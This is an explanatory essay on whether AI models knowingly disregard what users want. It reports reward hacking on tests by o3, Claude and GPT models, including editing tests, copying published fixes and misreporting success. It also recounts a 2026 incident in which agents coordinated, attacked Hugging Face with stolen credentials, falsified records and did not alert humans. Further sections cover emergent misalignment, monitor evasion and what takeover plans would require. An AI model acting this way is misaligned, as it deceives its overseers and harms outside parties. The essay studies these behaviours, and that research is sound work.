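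This comes close to a direct test of the engineering version of the common-sense argument. The model could tell what the user wanted, the user asked for it in plain words, and in most runs the model planned to do something else. People who attempted METR's tasks had money riding on their scores, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way. (People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did.)

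One possible excuse is that o3 treated the tests as a game in which finding a loophole is part of the challenge. The Alzheimer's prompt was meant to rule this out, though METR admits that the story was contrived enough for the model to see through it. METR also considered the cheating fairly harmless, because o3 openly described what it was doing and the resulting programs failed in obvious ways.

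*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* reports other tests in which o3 was likewise the most prone to cheat of five models, often after being told not to. Among Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4 cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. So o3's figures don't apply to language models in general.

Similar behavior continued into 2026. Rogero reports that METR saw Claude Opus 4.6 try to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. In June, the coding company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a set of programming problems. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful solutions as the result of finding a known answer instead of working one out. This figure is harder to interpret than METR's, because a programmer who finds a published fix for a bug is usually right to use it.

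The problem also occurs outside tests. The research group Transluce examined records of people using coding agents for real work, looking for agents that overstated their success or weakened the processes meant to check them. It rated nearly 2% of the sessions as severe. Most users evidently get roughly what they ask for, but at that rate a programmer who runs 20 sessions a week would meet a severe case about every two and a half weeks.

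### What else a model learns by cheating

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking*, a study of models that learned to cheat on programming tests during reinforcement learning. According to Rogero, learning to cheat drastically increased other misconduct that nobody had trained for, including deception, interference with monitoring systems and sabotage of safety research. Anthropic then trained the models on human feedback, which removed the bad behavior from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

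That result suggests that talking to a model is not a reliable way to judge it. The corrected model would have behaved well in a chat, but it could still have misbehaved when a company used it for complicated work.

A different remedy, called inoculation prompting, worked better. During training, Anthropic told the model that cheating on the tests was acceptable. The model could still learn to make a broken test report success, but training then rewarded it only for doing something it was allowed to do. If the model had been told to solve the problem honestly, training would also have rewarded it for ignoring the people in charge.

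Researchers don't understand well why inoculation prompting works. If this explanation is right, it gives some support to Mitchell's idea that understanding and values are connected, because the same line of code affects a model's character differently depending on whether the model takes it to be disobedience. But understanding people's wishes can also let a model learn to defy them, which a model that understood nothing about those wishes could not do. Later research found gaps in inoculation prompting, and Anthropic recommends it only as one safeguard among several.

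### The July 2026 incident

In its *Progress Report March* (2026), METR summarized a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents there plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without people's knowledge. In July, agents at OpenAI did something related on a large scale.

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can break into a program by using one specified flaw. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, so many agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to leave one another messages and sent more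 than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the required answers, but they believed that a scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to find out how to fool it. OpenAI had in fact set up no such check, so the answers would have passed. Although the agents were wrong about the scoring, they understood what people wanted from them.

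The agents were told to use only the specified flaw and warned that other methods would fail. One agent noted in its reasoning that the user had authorized work only on the target server. Another recognized that the attack was outside its intended scope, then continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no case in which an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was a legitimate part of its task.

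Moral concerns sometimes affected what the agents did. One refused to take part in the attack. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using stolen credentials. When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, a second agent vetoed the plan as social engineering, and the first dropped it. Such restraint was rare. Of the agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

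This was much closer to instrumental convergence than anything in the work on the Riemann hypothesis. Agents with a narrow task collected passwords and gained access to other people's computers because these might be useful for many purposes. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 66 expressed a broad interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. Their attitude to survival fits the theory less well. Several agents, including one that still had a very large budget, risked or sacrificed their own runs to get information for the others. That is a sensible choice for a machine that values the group's success, but Russell's coffee robot would never make it because it can't fetch coffee once it is off.

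The incident doesn't show how models behave in ordinary use. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards against hacking to test hacking ability. One researcher suggested that earlier training to cooperate with other agents might explain why they joined in so readily. But the remaining 5% or so were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model available to the public, and the task's instructions did not include attacking another company.

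### Misunderstanding and disregard

A system can produce a bad result because it doesn't understand what people want, because it understands but does something else, or because it has rationalized its shortcut as acceptable. The boat in CoastRunners is a clear example of the first, since the program had no concept of a race. Rogero describes another example, an image classifier meant to recognize pneumonia in chest scans. It learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients. More knowledge of medicine might have helped that system, as the common-sense argument would suggest.

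When o3 copied the scorer's answer, it could already say that the user would object, so it is harder to see what further knowledge would have helped. But METR also counted some less clear-cut cases as cheating. On one programming task, o3 often wrongly assumed that somebody had supplied the answers and tried to read them, and it may have thought this was allowed.

Rogero cites a 2026 benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning. Thaman takes this to suggest that models often frame exploits as legitimate problem-solving. People similarly justify padding an expense claim by saying that everybody else does it. A model that rationalizes cheating in this way might still cheat if it better understood what the user meant.

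Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organization, tested whether o3 would act on what it believed people wanted. They trained it to hold particular beliefs about what users and developers wanted and about what the grading program would reward, then gave it tasks on which the two conflicted. Rogero reports that o3 strongly favored the grader, and did so more as its training progressed. This is better evidence than a single instance of cheating, because the researchers supplied the beliefs and could see which ones the model acted on.

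These results count heavily against the last premise of the common-sense argument. Models usually act on what they know people want when the request is ordinary and nothing rewards them for doing otherwise. They are much less reliable when a shortcut would score better, and asking o3 to behave was not enough to stop it from taking shortcuts.

Marcus and Davis could still argue that cheating on a test is far less serious than killing people for their metal. They proposed rules against serious harm, and none of these experiments tested such a rule. The agent's veto of the email suggests that models may treat some acts as worse than others even while breaking rules. But the attack on Hugging Face damaged a company that had nothing to do with the test, so any limit these agents had allowed far more than people would have wanted.

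### How far to trust a model's account of itself

Much of the evidence that models knowingly disregard people's wishes comes from what the models wrote about their own conduct. Of these statements, general promises deserve the least trust. METR found that models would explain why cheating is wrong and claim that they would never do it, then do it anyway. Training rewards answers that people like to hear, so a model would probably promise not to cheat whether or not it would keep the promise.

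The ten "no" answers from o3 are more believable because they were admissions. They show that the model could recognize, when asked, that its plan went against the user's wishes, but it may not have considered those wishes when it made the plan.

The reasoning a model writes while working is better evidence on that point. In 2025, METR had OpenAI run an automated classifier over o3's private reasoning from 2,752 of METR's earlier queries. METR then read the 15 most suspicious cases and 10 chosen at random from the rest, and confirmed that the flagged reasoning discussed cheating. This reasoning closely matched what o3 had said in its answers.

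METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) found that when a model needed to reason in writing to use a clue, its reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice. A complicated plan is therefore hard to carry out without leaving written signs, though a simple shortcut may leave none. Google's experience with Gemini 4 Argon suggests that training can remove the signs without removing the shortcut.

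The agents in the July incident had a clear interest in deceiving the scorer, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of their actions. But the agents did little to disguise their reasoning, and one of them thought its reasoning might not be logged. They probably weren't writing for an audience, so their remarks about being outside the permitted scope are fairly credible.

METR's summary of those remarks is less certain. Three investigators had six days to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR did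 not catch the model lying, but said it couldn't be confident it would have noticed.

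## Whether more capable models fail less dangerously

A skeptic could accept all of METR's findings on o3 and the July agents and still expect later models to do better, as later aircraft crashed less often than early ones. Greater capability does remove some failures, since a model that can solve a problem honestly has less reason to cheat on it. But the misalignment argument depends on what kinds of failures remain.

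The failures that remain in more capable models might be random. A program that finds the animal in one photograph and misses it in the next is brittle in the way Mitchell, Marcus and Davis described, and engineers have ordinary remedies for that, such as running the program several times or adding a backup. But the remaining failures might also become more purposeful, as when the July agents stole credentials to find out how to fool a scorer. Backups would help much less against failures of this kind, and greater skill would make the model more effective at pursuing the wrong goal.

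### Scattered errors and consistent ones

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure which of these happens. The work came out of a fellowship program at Anthropic. Its co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein had suggested in 2023 that more intelligent agents behave less coherently, and that AI might therefore fail the way people often do, by being "a hot mess".

The researchers put the same question to the same model at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

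error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around their own average. For a set of questions, they then define:

error-incoherence = total variance ÷ total error

A value of 0 means that the model makes the same mistake every time, and a value of 1 means that its answers vary but are right on average.

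Suppose a question has four options, A is correct, and several models each answer it ten times. The table uses the Brier score, which gives the chosen option a 1 and the others a 0, then adds up the squared differences from the correct answer. (The main results use a formula with logarithms, but the researchers found qualitatively similar results with this one.)

| Ten answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
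|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| A four times, B six times | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| A four times; B, C and D twice each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.6 |
| A nine times, B once | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The two models in the middle are both right 40% of the time, but one leans toward a particular wrong answer and the other guesses among three. The last model is by far the best but has the highest error-incoherence, because the measure depends only on the kind of errors a model makes, not on how many.

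Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which had up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repaired real software, and answered questions about AI safety. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers in almost every attempt.

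The clearest result was that the longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from scatter. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate but more scattered. This doesn't prove that longer reasoning makes a model erratic, since a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the options than a short one.

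Model size had a more varied effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general-knowledge questions at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, the remaining errors became more consistent as the models grew. On the hardest ones, they stayed as scattered as before or became more so, though that trend was noisy. This happened because bias, the consistent part of the error, fell at a similar rate at every level, while variance, the scattered part, fell much more slowly on hard questions. Overall, the length of a model's reasoning was a stronger indicator of how scattered its errors were than its size.

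In another experiment, very small networks were trained to imitate a procedure that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they got better at pursuing the right target faster than they got better at reaching it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues suggest in their summary that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal nobody trained it to have. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Failures like this would vindicate the skeptics who feared machine stupidity, and would mean that greater capability doesn't fix the problem on hard tasks.

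### What error-incoherence leaves out

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on an AI forum, objects that the word "incoherence" suggests much more than the researchers measured. Its example is a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. At least 99.9% of this model's error comes from variance, but it hardly makes any errors, so nobody should infer that it would be bad at pursuing a goal.

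The post also argues that a consistent error can come from inability. The small networks that missed the bottom of the bowl weren't aiming somewhere else, so the change in their errors with size is little evidence about whether a powerful system would have the wrong aims. The post calls the results on size mixed at best, since errors became more consistent as models grew in many of the comparisons. One of the paper's authors accepted some of this in the comments. He wrote that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and that the paper didn't study whether errors within a single attempt are correlated.

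*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory of earlier games and a hidden way to find the solution. Three of the five models sometimes used it, often after several honest games. Once a model had cheated, it was almost certain to cheat again. If such a model starts cheating in half of its runs, its behavior will look random when runs are compared, even though it settles on a policy within a single run.

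Another problem with applying the paper to reward hacking is that, on the software tasks, Hägele and colleagues counted an error whenever a model's program failed a test. A model that passed every test by copying a published fix would have had no error, consistent or inconsistent.

The researchers split bias into two parts: how far a model falls short of its training objective, and how far that objective falls short of what people intended. They believe their tasks contained little of the second. They worry that, where an objective is badly specified, this second part would account for most of the remaining error as capable models eliminated their other errors. Taken at face value, their results make it seem less likely that a machine will invent its own goal and pursue it steadily, but they don't address Russell's worry about badly chosen objectives. The researchers conclude that reward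 hacking deserves relatively more attention.

### When a better optimizer does worse

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately trained AI systems on flawed objectives in four simulated settings: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river. They wrote nine rewards, each slightly different from what a designer would want. They made the systems more capable mainly by enlarging their neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In some settings they also tried longer training, finer control or better information.

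For five of the nine rewards, larger networks did better on the stated measure but worse on the intended one. In four of those cases, performance on the intended measure fell suddenly.

In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let cars merge onto a highway, which slowed everyone a little, while larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp. To see why stopping them earns more reward, suppose 20 cars are on the highway, one is waiting to join, and all have 10 miles to go. If it merges, everyone drives at 50 miles an hour and arrives in 12 minutes. If it stops, the other 20 drive at 60 and arrive in 10 minutes, which raises the average speed from 50 to about 57. But if the stranded driver takes two hours to arrive, the average journey rises from 12 minutes to about 15.

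The smaller networks had the same bad reward but hadn't found the trick. Anyone who tested only those would have seen decent traffic control and had little warning that larger networks would find it. This is a very small version of the turning point Bostrom imagined, and the networks didn't need to understand people or know they were being tested to reach it.

The other four rewards caused no such harm as the networks grew. In the Atari game, for example, the researchers rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected more points, which was the intended measure. One of the five failures is also debatable. The larger network in the COVID-19 simulation imposed restrictions earlier and so kept both hospital use and restrictions low. Its policy counts as misaligned because it ignored the political consequences of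 acting before people could see the danger, but some people would prefer it anyway. Since Pan and colleagues designed the rewards to be flawed, five in nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary designers' rewards will fail this way. The experiments do show that more capability can turn a harmless flaw in an objective into a harmful one.

### Cheating from one model to the next

For language models, the nearest equivalent is comparing how often successive models cheat. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety tests, warns against pooling these rates because each depends on the task and the software around the model. It also does not infer a general effect of model size from them. Comparisons within a single test are still informative, and several favor the skeptics.

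*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested models on 154 hard programming problems with test files that they could read and edit. Its results, updated in May 2026, show no significant trend in cheating over time across all developers, but a downward trend among Anthropic's reasoning models. In Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 88.5% of tasks and never cheated, whereas the older GPT-4o succeeded on 79.5% and cheated on 0.9%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which its developer trained heavily with reinforcement learning, had the highest cheating rate, at 13.9%. A sibling model without that training cheated 0.6% of the time, which suggests that the kind of training matters more than capability.

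Anthropic reported a similar improvement in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of that document, the model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, compared with 45% for Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt discouraged cheating, the rates fell to 20% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6.

Later in 2026 the numbers moved sharply in both directions. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, a study from the data company Scale AI, examined 3,810 attempts that had passed a benchmark. They confirmed cheating only where the record showed how the model did it, that it did so knowingly, and that the trick bore on its grade. These are their results for SWEBench Pro, a set of software repairs:

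| Model | Tasks passed and compared | Share with confirmed cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Most of the rise came from models that looked up the official fix in the project's stored history. The fall is partly due to how cheating is counted, because a model that stops cheating often fails the task instead, and failed tasks are left out of the comparison. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, which had cheated on 12 of those. But on the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5 cheated on 24 and Fable 5.1 on four, so most of the improvement remains when they are compared on the same tasks.

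Luo and colleagues don't attribute their result to better alignment. They hadn't standardized each model's access to the internet or to the stored history, so some models may have cheated less because they couldn't reach the answers. Still, their figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that cheating must rise with capability.

A falling rate can also mean that the benchmark has become too easy. Suppose a model cheats on half of the problems it can't solve honestly. If it can solve 60% of a benchmark, it will cheat on 20% of it. A later version that can solve 90% will cheat on only 5%, even though it is just as willing to cheat. When people give it harder work, the rate goes back up. Gabor and colleagues say they can't rule this out as an explanation for the downward trend in their results.

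*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) provides some support for the view that more capable models fail less dangerously. Gui chose 20 hard problems from three large software projects and removed the answers from the environment, so that cheating could not succeed. Nearly every model still tried to cheat. Typically a model began honestly, got stuck, and then searched the project's history for the future fix. Some went on to search the raw storage beneath that history and finally the whole disk. Such attempts were rare on easier problems and more common on harder ones. Gui regards them as a shortcut that models learned in training environments where answers had leaked, rather than a sign of intelligence. If Gui is right, developers could stop teaching models this shortcut. The study didn't include Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show whether developers have already done so.

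In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) said it could become more concerned about catastrophic misalignment if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had already reported cases in which one copy of a model tried to get another to conceal evidence. METR thought that only deep access to a company's internal systems could settle whether models were evading detection.

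If both high and low rates of cheating count as evidence of misalignment, no result could reassure anyone. METR's worry is reasonable only if a model can hide what it does and shows some sign that it might. Fable 5.1 meets part of this condition, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as among the most capable models the company has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks. Evasion seems less likely than the other explanations for Luo and colleagues' results, because copying an answer usually leaves a command in the record.

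### How harm can grow while failures become rarer

Even an honest fall in the failure rate doesn't settle whether a model is less dangerous. The harm people should expect depends on two other numbers as well:

expected harm = number of tasks × failure rate × average harm per failure

A company might use an older model for small jobs that somebody checks. When a better one arrives, it gives the model far more work and more authority. With invented figures:

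| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per year | 1 million | 100 million |
| Failure rate | 2% | 0.1% |
| Failures per year | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Average harm per failure | $50 | $500 |
| Expected harm per year | $1 million | $50 million |

The newer model is 20 times more reliable, but the expected harm is 50 times greater. To keep the expected harm the same, the failure rate would have had to fall a thousandfold, to 0.002%. If the company had kept the newer model on the same million small jobs, the harm would have fallen to $50,000, so greater capability doesn't cause the increase by itself. The additional work presumably has benefits too, so the company may still have made a sensible choice. But someone who looks only at the failure rate would miss the increase in harm.

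OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the most common kind of misconduct occurred in about a quarter of a percent of coding tasks taken from OpenAI's own employees. At that rate, a million tasks a day would produce about 2,500 cases, most of them presumably minor.

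In its assessment of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", even though it judged the model better behaved overall than Mythos 5. It saw the model work around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, always to finish a user's task. Anthropic attributed the higher estimate to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, so a low rate of everyday misconduct had not settled the question of rare disasters.

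The severity of the worst day also depends on whether failures are random. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model, each with a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day. On average, one copy fails per day. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more copies fail on the same day is roughly one in ten million. If they share a cause, such as a goal every copy has or a message every copy reads, there might be a one in a thousand chance that all of them fail at once, which still averages one failure a day. The July incident was closer to the second case, since the agents followed one another's lead.

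### Whether brittleness would spoil a bad plan

The unreliability that makes AI frustrating to use might also protect people from it. A misaligned system that wanted to seize power would presumably need a long plan, and long tasks are where Hägele and colleagues found the most scattered errors. If each step succeeds with probability *s* and one mistake ruins everything:

chance that a plan of *n* steps succeeds = *s*ⁿ

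A system that gets 99% of steps right has less than a 1% chance of completing a 500-step plan. This is a good reason to doubt that a model which still bungles ordinary projects could carry out a takeover, whatever its goals. It also gives some mathematical support to Agar's argument about clumsy agents, because people have a chance to notice a system that usually fails partway.

However, this protection weakens quickly as reliability rises. At 99.9% reliability per step, the same plan succeeds about 61% of the time. Real plans also allow for mistakes, since an agent that gets an error message can try something else. And if 700 copies each made an independent attempt at the original 99% reliability per step, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 99%, provided nobody stopped the rest after the first one failed. The outcome then depends on how quickly people notice the failures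 and whether they act on them.

A system can be dangerous without being especially coherent. One commenter on the criticism of the "Hot Mess" paper compares humanity's position to that of an ant colony beside something more capable. The ants' preferences will soon have little effect on what happens, even if their neighbor has no single overriding purpose. Humans, for example, have built over many anthills despite being inconsistent and often working against their own plans.

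Much of the misconduct researchers have observed so far didn't require a long plan. Copying an answer, for example, takes a few commands, so brittleness offers little protection against it. Brittleness does offer some protection against long plans, but companies are working hard to make agents less brittle because they want them to finish a month's work without supervision. An agent that can recover from its mistakes during a month of honest work could probably do the same while carrying out a month-long plan of its own.
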